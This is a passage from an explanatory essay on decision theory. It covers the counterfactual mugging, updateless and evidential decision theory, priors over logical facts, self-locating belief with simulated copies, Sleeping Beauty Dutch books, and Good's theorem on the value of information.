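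Carlsmith also suggests that one-boxers have more at stake than they might think. In the case of the great-grandfather who left two boxes in the attic, an agent might carry the opaque box downstairs, open it and find the million. The agent can still go back for the thousand, and EDT now recommends doing so. A predictor who forecasts the whole episode will foresee the second trip and leave the opaque box empty. To get the million when the thousand stays within reach, an EDT agent has to bind itself or stick to its plan after seeing the money.

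### Why the present viewpoint might prevail

The opposing principle is called Guaranteed Payoffs, a name Carlsmith takes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each option will pay should choose the one that pays most. All three updateless proposals violate the principle after tails. Carlsmith doesn't think the violation is decisive, but still describes it as "burning money for certain".

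DiGiovanni defends the present viewpoint for the same reasons he gives for refusing to pay, which are that the heads world doesn't exist and that an agent can choose only among the acts now available. After tails, an agent that signed nothing can pay or refuse, but it can't choose to have followed a plan from the start. He allows that someone might accept the authority of the earlier viewpoint as a basic principle, and says he couldn't call such a person wrong.

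One of DiGiovanni's readers questions whether this position is consistent. Agents that foresee such conflicts and can change themselves will often make themselves updateless, and their successors will inherit the change. In the long run, most decisions will therefore come from agents that have stopped updating in this way, and the reader finds it strange that updating could be correct if hardly anyone does it. DiGiovanni replies that those agents were bound by their predecessors, whereas he has no predecessor who bound him. He would adopt a policy of not updating because he expected it to help him in the future, and after the coin lands tails he can expect no such help.

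DiGiovanni's argument also escapes Meacham's complaint about binding. He says that an EDT agent can avoid predictable losses by committing itself, and Meacham would answer that some agents can't. But DiGiovanni doesn't think an agent does badly if it hasn't committed itself and refuses to pay after tails, because refusing is the best choice available by its present credences. Calling the result bad requires counting the $10,000 the agent would have missed on heads, and whether to count that money is the point in dispute.

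Meacham finds a similar circularity in an objection to his own view. People often ask him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility with current credences, the question assumes that the standard theory is correct. If it means following his own rule, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. He would judge the theories by how well their verdicts match intuition across many cases. The counterfactual mugging can't contribute much to that test, since people's intuitions about it conflict.

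Carlsmith suspects that part of the disagreement is verbal. Both sides agree that it is good to be the kind of agent who pays, and that one should commit to paying when one can. He thinks they may disagree only about whether to call the payment itself rational. But he also describes a case where the disagreement matters in practice. Aliens want to enslave humanity and take the Earth intact, and you have a button that destroys the world. They will stay away if they predict that you would press it on seeing them invade. Being enslaved is better than death, and freedom is far better than both. The best plan may be to press the button if they come. But if they predict wrongly and invade, following the plan means destroying the world after the deterrent has already failed. Losing $100 in the mugging has the same structure, but it is much easier to accept.

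### No-mega and the choice of a prior

An updateless agent also needs to know which earlier viewpoint to adopt. The choice can matter a lot, as with No-mega, a being from the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging* that pays $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega.

Suppose that the agent will meet exactly one of these beings, that both predict perfectly, and that the chance of meeting No-mega is r. The plan to pay Omega earns $4,950 on average if the agent meets Omega and nothing if it meets No-mega. The plan to refuse earns nothing from Omega and $10,000 from No-mega:

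V(plan to pay) = 4,950(1 − r)

V(plan to refuse) = 10,000r

Paying is the better plan when 4,950 is greater than 14,950r, which means r is below about 0.33. If the agent might meet neither being, only their relative probabilities matter, and paying is the better plan when No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega.

Several readers thought No-mega was irrelevant because the agent in the original case has already met Omega. One replied that the agent commits to paying only in the exact situation Nesov described. But No-mega withholds its money from agents with that disposition, so narrowing the commitment doesn't avoid the loss. To dismiss No-mega, the agent has to update on having met Omega, and it then needs a reason not to update on the coin landing tails as well.

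With r at one half, the recommendation changes twice as the agent learns more:

| What the agent knows | Plan to pay | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It will meet one of the two beings | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| It has met Omega, but hasn't learned how the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
| It has met Omega and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

The usual argument for paying relies on the middle row, where the agent knows about the game but not the result of the toss. In Nesov's case the agent is never in that position, because it learns both at once. We can't justify using the middle row instead of the top one by appealing to what the agent would have wanted earlier, since in both rows it knows less than it does when asked to pay.

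A reader proposed protecting the plan to pay by adding a mirror image of No-mega that gives $10,000 to those who would pay Omega. If the mirror image is exactly as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out, and any chance of meeting Omega makes paying the best plan. Equal likelihood is plausible if the agent has no evidence about any of these beings, but the result then depends on treating imaginary beings even-handedly. An ordinary EDT agent that has met Omega can ignore all the imaginary beings.

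Meacham suggests that the initial credences in his rule might be the first ones the agent actually had, the ones it ought to have with no evidence, or the ones an ideal subject in its situation would start with. Carlsmith has doubts about going back so far. The agent's childhood self may have been ignorant, or a firm believer in a religion the agent has since rejected, and few people would want to live by that child's plans. An idealised starting point avoids those errors, but nobody has ever occupied it, and Carlsmith doesn't know how to work out what plans it would lead to. *Embedded Agency* adds that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of new possibilities, which their earlier selves had no plans for.

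### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Carlsmith's version of the mugging replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega makes a commitment before she knows whether the X-th digit is odd or even. If the digit is odd, she will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, she will give the agent $1,000,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, so she asks for the $1,000.

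An agent that had considered odd and even equally likely would value the plan to pay at ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000, or $499,500. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin, but it is harder to say which prior the credence of one half comes from. Before the coin toss, there was a time when either side could still come up, but there was no such time for the digit, because the definition of pi always determined it, even while the agent hadn't worked it out.

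*Embedded Agency* notes that standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore have been certain from the start that the digit is odd. Under that prior, the plan to pay is worth −$1,000 and the plan to refuse is worth nothing, so even an updateless agent refuses. To get the $499,500, the agent must use the prior of a reasoner who knows less mathematics, and it needs a way to decide how much less. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of pi after the decimal point, which is 1. Few people would hand over $1,000 because that digit might have been even. But a child who has never heard of pi could think it might be even, and most adults could think the same about the millionth digit. An agent that calculates faster might never have been unsure about either digit.

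Forgetting the fact is also difficult. An agent can recover its viewpoint before a coin toss by removing the result and keeping everything else it knows. But if it removes only the parity of the digit, the rest of its mathematics still implies that the digit is odd. It must also give up some of its other mathematical beliefs or stop drawing conclusions from them, and there are many ways to do either.

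The even case then requires the agent to reason about something impossible. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so "if the digit were even, Omega would give me the million" is no better supported than "if the digit were even, Omega would give me nothing". Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals and say these rule out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. In 2019 they listed combining updateless choice with uncertainty about logic among the major open problems of decision theory.

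Carlsmith chose a digit of pi to make it harder to justify paying by appealing to concern for people in other branches or possible worlds. He admits that such concern may still apply, depending on how Omega picked X. If she drew X at random from a long list of positions, about half of which hold even digits, then even an ideal mathematician could give odd and even equal weight before the draw. Under that prior, the plan to pay would be worth about $499,500, and the digit would raise no more difficulty than a coin, unlike in cases where X was fixed from the beginning.

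Ordinary EDT needs no special prior even when a digit's parity replaces the coin toss. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has some actual credence that it is even, and can use that credence to decide whether to sign a contract. But it should consider the contract before calculating the digit, because once it finds that the digit is odd, it will refuse to sign the contract or pay Omega.

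## When the agent may be a simulation run by the predictor

An EDT agent refuses to pay after tails because it is certain that the coin did not land heads. That certainty is harder to justify if the predictor uses an obvious method of forecasting, which is to run a copy of the agent, ask it to pay and see what it does. The copy has to believe that the coin landed tails, since the predictor wants to know what the agent would do in that situation. So even when the coin lands heads, a copy may be told that it landed tails and asked for $100. An agent in this position can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy.

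Suppose that the game has the following rules, and that the agent knows them:

- If the coin lands tails, the predictor tells the real person so and asks for $100. It runs no copy.
- If the coin lands heads, the predictor runs one copy of the person, tells the copy that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. If the copy pays, the real person receives $10,000. The predictor then switches the copy off, and the real person never hears "tails".

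The copy reasons exactly as the real person would, so both give the same answer. The copy's $100 is simulated too, so paying it costs nobody anything. Nesov stipulated an honest predictor, so this version needs an exception for what the predictor tells the copy, which is false. The predictor still never lies to real people.

### Three rules for self-locating belief

An agent who hears "tails" must decide how confident to be that the coin really landed heads. Philosophers disagree about how to answer such questions, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three rules. Under each rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by a factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

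| Rule | Factor for each possible world |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence |
| Self-sampling assumption with a maximal reference class (maximal SSA) | the fraction of all its observers who have the agent's evidence |
| Self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class (minimal SSA) | 1 if at least one observer in it has the agent's evidence, otherwise 0 |

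A reference class is the group of observers from which the agent treats itself as a random draw. The maximal reference class contains everyone, and the minimal one contains only those with the same evidence as the agent. DiGiovanni counts moments of observation instead of people, so someone who wakes up twice counts twice.

In the heads world there are two observers, the real person and the copy, but only the copy hears "tails". In the tails world there is one observer, who hears "tails". If h is the agent's credence in heads, and it cares about the real person's money, the news values are:

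V(pay) = 10,000h − 100(1 − h)

V(refuse) = 0

| Rule | Factor for heads | Factor for tails | Credence in heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| Maximal SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | about $3,267 |
| Minimal SSA | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | $4,950 |

EDT now recommends paying under every rule. The agent needs a credence in heads of only 1/101, close to the 1% threshold for an agent that doubts a report of the toss. CDT also recommends paying and assigns the same values, because if the agent is the copy, its paying causes the real person to receive $10,000.

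The credence of 1/3 in heads depends on counting no other observers. If ten bystanders exist whichever way the coin lands, the agent's share of the observers is 1/12 on heads and 1/11 on tails, and its credence in heads under maximal SSA rises to 11/23, or about 48%. With billions of bystanders, it is almost exactly one half.

### Running the copy on both sides

The predictor might instead make its forecast before the toss, and so run a copy whichever way the coin lands. The copy's answer still matters only on heads. On tails, two observers now hear "tails", the copy and the real person, and the figures become:

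| Rule | Factor for heads | Factor for tails | Credence in heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | about $3,267 |
| Maximal SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | about $3,267 |
| Minimal SSA | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | $4,950 |

With a prize of $10,000 the agent pays in any case, but smaller prizes can make an EDT agent that follows SIA depart from the best plan. Ex ante, the plan to pay is worthwhile whenever the prize is more than $100, yet this agent pays only if the prize is more than $200. It gives tails double weight because both the real person and the copy hear "tails" when the coin lands tails. It also counts the full $100 in both positions, since even the copy can infer from its own choice to pay that the real person is paying. A CDT agent with the same credences counts the $100 only in the position where it is the real person, so it pays whenever the prize is more than $100.

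### An agent that cares only about its own pocket

So far the agent has cared about the real person's money even if it is the copy. Suppose instead it cares only about its own money. If it is the copy, it gets nothing whatever it does, because the $10,000 goes to somebody else. If it is the real person, the coin landed tails and paying loses $100. When the predictor runs a copy only on heads, the expected value of paying is −100(1 − h), which is −$50 under SIA and minimal SSA and about −$67 under maximal SSA. Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent refuses. If the predictor runs the copy on both heads and tails, the agent is less likely to be the real person, so the expected loss from paying is smaller, but the agent still refuses.

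In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith objects to using simulations to defend CDT in Newcomb's problem. He first supposes that the copy and the real person both want the real person to be rich, and that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either and is 99% confident that both take one box. Under CDT, the expected value is then $995,005 for taking one box and $495,505 for taking two. But if each cares only about itself, and the agent is 99% confident that both take two boxes, the expected values are $5,000 for one box and $5,500 for two. The copy is about to be switched off and has no reason to care about the boxes, so only the real person's payoff counts, and it is higher with two boxes.

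One could reply that a copy ought to care about its original. Carlsmith answers that this criticises what the agent wants, not how it chooses, and that decision theorists don't usually object to an agent's wants. The objection weakens EDT's case for paying the mugger more than its case for taking one box. In Newcomb's problem, even a selfish EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is evidence about the contents of a box that it may be about to open itself. In the mugging, a selfish agent that hears "tails" can never receive the prize.

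### Predictors that do not simulate

Carlsmith also doubts that an accurate predictor has to simulate anyone. The predictor might read the agent's genes, or watch many people who resemble the agent. Nobody would then hear "tails" when the coin landed heads, so an agent that knew this and heard "tails" could again be certain of tails and would refuse to pay. He adds that simulations don't explain his own inclination to take one box, since he doesn't ask how the predictor makes its predictions when he imagines the trial runs with play money.

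But the agent may not know the predictor's method, and even a small chance that it uses a copy can be enough to make the agent pay. Let s be the prior probability that this predictor uses a copy on heads. Under SIA and minimal SSA, the agent's credence in heads after the request is s / (1 + s), so an agent that cares about the real person's money pays if s is above 1%. Under maximal SSA, the threshold is 2%. Nesov doesn't say how Omega makes its predictions. For the agent to remain certain of tails, he would have to add that Omega doesn't use copies that hear "tails", and that the agent knows this.

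Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest a way to do without literal simulations. If something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy and allow that it might itself be that copy, even if the copy is only a forecast in the predictor's mind. This is a large step, since a forecast based on someone's genes doesn't seem to have a point of view that the agent could occupy. The suggestion also doesn't help when the agent can tell itself apart from its counterpart. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent in a blue hat knows that its twin wears a red one, so it knows which of the two it is, but he thinks it should still cooperate if their choices are closely correlated.

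### A letter that a copy may be reading

Treutlein applies the idea to Evidential Blackmail, the original form of XOR Blackmail. He argues that a simulation works only if the person inside can't tell it from reality, so anyone whom a predictor simulates should be unsure whether they are real or simulated. Such a person reasons more impartially, because they don't yet know their exact place in the thought experiment.

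Whether the possibility of being a simulation stops an EDT agent from paying depends on the rule for self-locating belief. Suppose the homeowner has a 1% chance of termites and the predictor always makes its forecast by showing the letter to a copy of her. Someone then reads the letter whether or not there are termites. Under minimal SSA, reading it rules nothing out, so the probability of termites stays at 1% whether or not she pays. The expected value is −$10,990 if she pays and −$10,000 if she refuses, the same as before any letter arrived, so she refuses.

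Under SIA she pays. If she is someone who pays, one observer (the copy) reads the letter when there are termites and two read it when there are none, so the probability of termites falls to about 0.5%. If she is someone who refuses, two observers read it when there are termites and one when there are none, so the probability rises to about 2%. The expected value of paying is then about −$6,020, and that of refusing is about −$19,802. Maximal SSA gives the same figures because the total number of observers never changes. Her doubt about whether she is a copy greatly reduces the advantage of paying, but only minimal SSA leads her to follow the best plan.

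### Can causal decision theory reach the best plan this way?

In the mugging with a copy, CDT recommends what only updateless theories recommended before. Cooper and colleagues examine how far this result extends. Their first example is Newcomb's problem with an agent that thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is therefore (0.5 × 1,000,000) − (0.5 × 1,000), or $499,500.

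A fallible predictor might fill the box 75% of the time for agents who take one box and 25% of the time for those who take both. This can be modeled as a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads it fills the box at random. The agent therefore makes one choice on heads and two on tails, counting the simulation's. With a credence of one half in heads, the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and under CDT the expected value of taking one box is $249,250 higher than that of taking both. With SIA's credence of 1/3 in heads, the chance of being the simulation is also 1/3, and the difference is $332,667. That is exactly two-thirds of the $499,000 by which taking one box is the better plan ex ante.

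The match is no accident. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that when an agent's choice is correlated only with the choices of exact copies, CDT combined with this way of counting them always permits the best plan. Cooper and colleagues try to extend the result by replacing other kinds of correlation with imaginary copies. In one of their cases, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to make the choice twice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with this probability:

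F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her for each choice, then having a 5/6 chance of doing what most of them do and a 1/6 chance of doing the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated and applies CDT.

An exact model of this sort exists only if the correlation follows a certain kind of polynomial, but if the correlation is continuous, a series of models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make the other party's behaviour jump, the paper finds that in some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs will lead CDT to the best plan. Even where the method works, CDT may permit other plans as well as the best one. The method also assumes that the agent cares about the same outcomes whichever copy it turns out to be,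 so it does not apply to Carlsmith's selfish agents.

### Sleeping Beauty and a sure loss

SIA helps CDT towards the best plan because a CDT agent ignores what its copies do. An EDT agent already takes its copies into account, and combining EDT with SIA can guarantee that it loses money. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. The question is how confident she should be that the coin landed heads.

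"Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake up at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the experiment were repeated many times. SIA gives 1/3, since tails leads to two awakenings and heads to only one. Both versions of SSA give 1/2 if we count only the awakenings.

Rachael Briggs devised a pair of bets for a Beauty who follows EDT and is a thirder. In this version, ε is a small sum that makes each bet slightly attractive:

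| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet, offered once | wins 15 + 2ε | loses 15 − ε |
| Waking bet, offered at each awakening | loses 20 − ε | wins 5 + ε, twice |
| Total | loses 5 − 3ε | loses 5 − 3ε |

On Sunday her credence in heads is one half, so the Sunday bet is worth 3ε/2 and she takes it. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/3. She also knows that on tails she makes the same choice on both days, so she counts the tails winnings twice:

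V(waking bet) = ⅓ × (−20 + ε) + ⅔ × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

She takes this bet too. If ε is 10 cents, she thinks she is gaining 15 cents on Sunday and about 17 cents each time she wakes, but she loses $4.70 whichever way the coin lands.

She counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. An EDT agent with a credence of 1/2 would value the waking bet at −5 + 3ε/2 and refuse it. A CDT agent with a credence of 1/3 would also refuse it, because she would count only the present day's winnings and value the bet at −10/3 + ε.

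An agent can also lose money by undercounting the second awakening. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) describes an earlier pair of bets by Christopher Hitchcock. The Sunday bet loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The waking bet, offered at each awakening, wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. An agent that accepts every bet loses 5 either way, because it makes the waking bet twice on tails. A CDT agent with a credence of one half considers each bet fair and would accept them all for a small added payment. An EDT agent with the same credence turns the waking bet down because it takes into account that it would lose the 10 twice on tails.

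Briggs also proved that CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing are both safe from any sure loss of this kind, assuming Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Work on games in which players forget uses similar pairings. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) treat EDT with "generalized double halving" as one of two natural alternatives to choosing the best plan in advance. A double halfer keeps a credence of one half even after learning that it is Monday, as minimal SSA requires. Maximal SSA would raise the credence to 2/3, and halfers who do this are open to a different sure loss.

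### The calculator that counts twice

In Paul Christiano's calculator case, which involves no sleeping drug, someone offers him a bet on a mathematical statement X that he thinks is 50% likely to be true. His calculator, which is right 99% of the time, outputs "true". He thinks he should now bet as if X were 99% likely. At that probability, a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false has an expected loss of about $9.

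Now suppose that the universe is so large that it contains many copies of Christiano, each with a calculator and the same bet, and that he cares about the copies' winnings as much as his own. Those who see the answer "true" all decide alike. If X is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and can win the dollar. If X is false, only 1% of them see "true" and can lose the thousand. Averaged over all the copies, accepting is worth:

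(0.99 × 0.99 × $1) − (0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000) = about $0.88

So EDT recommends a bet that looked terrible. The calculator's answer has raised his credence in X from 50% to 99%, and 99 times as many of his copies would win the bet if X is true as would lose it if X is false. He would therefore accept odds of up to 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, as if he were 99.99% confident in X.

Christiano removes the duplication by keeping his credence at the prior of 50%. The evidence then counts only through the numbers of copies, so he values accepting at about −$4.51 and refuses. Minimal SSA has the same effect, because in such a large universe some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true, so seeing it rules nothing out. Christiano concludes that an EDT agent should not update on its observations before calculating expected utility. The argument relies on his caring about the copies. Someone who cares only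 about his own winnings counts the evidence once and can update as usual.

### White rooms and black rooms

If updating were the whole problem, an EDT agent would be safe with minimal SSA. Conitzer constructs a case in which it isn't. The researchers always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, again without any memory of Monday on Tuesday, and two fair coins settle the colour of her room. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. The other makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour:

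| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Before the experiment, a bookie sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if there is a grey room. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if there is no grey room. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 overall whether or not there is a grey room. If there is one, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the later one. If there isn't, she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 on each of the two later ones.

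The grey bet has an expected gain of 1, so she takes it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences contain a white room, each of them exactly once, so all three rules for self-locating belief give each sequence a credence of 1/3. Her credence that there is no grey room is therefore 2/3. The situation in a black room is a mirror image of this one, and if she accepts the bet here she should expect to accept it there:

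V(accept) = ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4

An EDT agent accepts. A CDT agent counts only the 9 from the present room, calculates an expected value of ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and refuses. Before the experiment, the expected loss from accepting in every white or black room is 3.

Conitzer attributes the error to a biased sample. Black rooms occur in three of the four sequences, and the bet in a black room loses money only in "black, then grey". A Beauty in a white room has ruled out that sequence, so she credits her present choice with the black-room bets that win but not the ones that lose. Briggs's proof doesn't cover her case because her information is no longer the same at every awakening.

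She could avoid this by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could also stipulate that brain scans have shown Beauty that the colour of a room doesn't influence her decisions. With these sums, she accepts even if the connection is imperfect, as long as accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by more than a third.

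Beauty's loss doesn't depend on the bookie knowing more than she does. He can go to sleep and lose his memory when she does, and he needs to know only the colour of the room. She would still take every bet if he told her his whole strategy in advance. Memory loss isn't essential either, since the white and black rooms could hold two women who reason alike and bet from a joint account. Conitzer admits that a sure loss to a pair is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss to one person. He also doubts that his argument extends to cases with lesions or predictors, where an act is evidence about something other than a similar choice. An updateless EDT agent takes only the grey bet, because that is the best plan as judged before the experiment starts.

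### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni accepts these calculations but still thinks that an EDT agent may follow SIA or maximal SSA. He treats Briggs's bets as he treats the counterfactual mugging. In his view, if Beauty can make a binding commitment on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she should take the waking bet when she wakes, whether or not she took the Sunday bet.

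A critic can ask what it means for her to have a credence of 1/3 in heads if she would bind herself not to act on it. DiGiovanni replies that her beliefs still guide her whenever she has a choice left to make. He also rejects the charge of double counting, because the probability of the tails world and the number of her choices she influences there are different things, and he sees nothing wrong with letting both affect her decision.

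His other main argument is that beliefs should be based on evidence. The sure loss in Briggs's case arises only if Beauty follows EDT, and the one in Christiano's case only if he cares about his copies. To avoid both losses, people would have to base their beliefs about how the coin landed partly on how much they trust EDT and how generous they are, which DiGiovanni calls "bizarrely ad hoc". One of his readers agrees that this would be bizarre, and takes it as a sign that SIA or EDT is wrong. The reader compares them to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but following both adds the red twice. DiGiovanni replies that SIA and EDT aren't recipes for the same thing, since SIA concerns what to believe and EDT concerns what to do.

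He also argues that refusing to update can go wrong in the opposite direction. Ten people stand in a room with their eyes closed. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of them, chosen at random, if it lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails (the amounts are added here for illustration). Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth (½ × 1/10 × 5) − (½ × 1) to each person, an expected loss of 25 cents. Under minimal SSA, someone in a red jacket keeps a credence of one half in heads. If she cares only about her own money, she values the bet at +$2 and accepts. Under SIA or maximal SSA, her credence in heads is 1/11, so the bet is worth about −45 cents and she refuses.

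So no single rule for self-locating belief makes every EDT agent follow the best plan. SIA gives too much weight to worlds with more copies when the agent cares about copies that choose as it does. Minimal SSA gives those worlds too little weight when the agent cares only about itself or when its choice is only weakly correlated with the other copies' choices. This weakens the case for choosing a rule by its betting results, but the losses remain. A Beauty who follows EDT and SIA and can't bind herself gains nothing by foreseeing what she will do, because she will take the waking bet even if she turns down the Sunday bet. On Sunday, she expects the waking bet to lose her about $5.

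## Whether the agent wants to see the coin

On Sunday, a Beauty who follows EDT and SIA would pay to stop her later self from betting. Similarly, an agent that hears of the counterfactual mugging before it knows the result wants its later self to pay the $100 on tails, but it can foresee that it will refuse once it has seen tails. One way to prevent the refusal is not to look at the coin.

EDT scores acts by how welcome the news of them would be. Whether the agent wants to know something before it decides is a separate question. For most decisions, knowing more helps, or at worst makes no difference. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, but the proof fails for EDT.

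### Good's theorem

According to Good's theorem, if information is free, deciding after getting it has at least as high an expected utility as deciding now. The expected utility is higher if the information might change the decision. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript from the 1920s.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet at even money on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose you think the horse has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing to you. A tipster offers a free forecast. You think he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse's chance is 70% if he forecasts a win and 30% if he forecasts a loss. You would bet if he forecast a win, with an expected gain of 40 cents, and keep your dollar if he forecast a loss. The tip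 is therefore worth 20 cents on average, although it will sometimes mislead you.

The proof compares two sums. Let K stand for the possible states of the world and e for the possible results of looking:

Decide now: max over A of [ Σe ΣK Pr(K and e) × u(A, K) ]

Look first: Σe [ max over A of ΣK Pr(K and e) × u(A, K) ]

Both lines add up the same kind of terms, but in the first the agent must pick a single act for all results, while in the second it picks the best act for each result. It could still pick the same act every time, so the second sum can't be smaller than the first. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation, where a government that gives each American state the tax regime that maximises income there will do at least as well as one that imposes a single regime on all fifty.

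The proof needs several assumptions. One is that looking doesn't change the facts. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Another is that the agent expects to learn and choose sensibly afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason not to observe anything, because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

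EDT has trouble with a different assumption of the proof, that neither looking nor choosing is evidence about the payoffs. The proof assumes this by using the same term Pr(K and e) in both lines and for every act. But EDT uses credences conditional on what the agent does, including whether it looks. If looking is evidence that the payoffs are worse, the two lines no longer add up the same terms. Pruss (2026), which relies on Good's theorem, avoids this problem by assuming that its case is "non-Newcombian". The tipster's forecast meets that condition because listening to him tells you nothing about the horse's legs, but the predictor's coin does not meet it.

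### The price of leaving the coin covered

Suppose the predictor has tossed the coin and covered it. The agent knows the rules and must say whether it authorises a $100 payment, which the predictor will collect only if the coin landed tails. The agent may look at the coin before answering. If the coin landed heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it forecast that the agent would have authorised the payment had the coin landed tails. The forecast is perfect and takes account of whether the agent looks. The predictor runs no copies of the agent, so the agent can trust what it sees.

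If the agent looks and sees tails, it will refuse, because authorising would only lose it $100. If it sees heads, its answer makes no difference, because the prize depends on what it would have done on tails, and the predictor has foreseen that it would refuse. The agent therefore gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

If the agent doesn't look, its credence in heads is still one half when it answers. Authorising the payment is worth $4,950, the value of the plan to pay, and refusing is worth nothing, so it authorises:

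V(look) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

V(don't look) = ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

EDT therefore recommends paying up to $4,950 to keep the coin covered. The agent would pay the same for a contract that bound it to pay on tails. Both prices fall together if the predictor is less accurate.

Good's calculation gives a different answer. Suppose the agent is certain that it will leave the coin covered and authorise the payment, and therefore that the predictor has forecast this. If it stays certain of the forecast while it considers looking, it will expect to collect $10,000 on heads and keep its $100 on tails. Looking then seems worth $5,000, $50 more than not looking. But if the agent did look, it should conclude that the predictor had forecast a refusal, and it should no longer expect the $10,000 on heads.

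Less reliable information about the toss might do no harm, because the agent has to fear only information good enough to change its answer. If a friend who is right 98% of the time reports the toss, the agent will authorise the payment whatever he says, so it has no reason to avoid him. If he were right 99.5% of the time, the agent would refuse after hearing "tails" and would forfeit nearly all of the $4,950.

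The agent's attitude also reverses once it has seen tails. If it then forgot the result, it would authorise the payment and lose $100, so it will now give up to $100 to avoid forgetting. Before seeing the coin, it would have given $4,950 to avoid learning how it landed. In Nesov's original case, the agent can only want to avoid forgetting, because it learns the rules and the result in the same conversation.

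### A dollar not to see into the box

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar choice in a version of Newcomb's problem they call Optional Newcomb. Before the agent chooses between one box and two, the experimenters say they will show it what the opaque box contains unless it pays them $1. The predictor is very good at forecasting whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take. It has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

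An EDT agent that sees the contents will take both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty. It can foresee this and knows that the predictor could too, so it expects to see an empty box. If it pays the dollar not to look, it will take only the opaque box and probably find the million. EDT therefore recommends paying. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent expects $990,000 if it chooses without looking and $11,000 if it looks, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to look.

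Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives two conditions that would restore the theorem for EDT. First, the probability of seeing each result if the agent looks must equal the probability that the result is true if the agent takes any given act without looking. Optional Newcomb breaks this condition, because the box is probably empty if the agent looks and probably full if it takes one box without looking. Second, given the act and the fact that looking would reveal, each payoff must be equally likely whether or not the agent looks. The covered coin meets the first condition but breaks the second. Heads is equally likely whether or not the agent looks, but if the coin landed heads, only an agent that authorised the payment without looking can expect $10,000.

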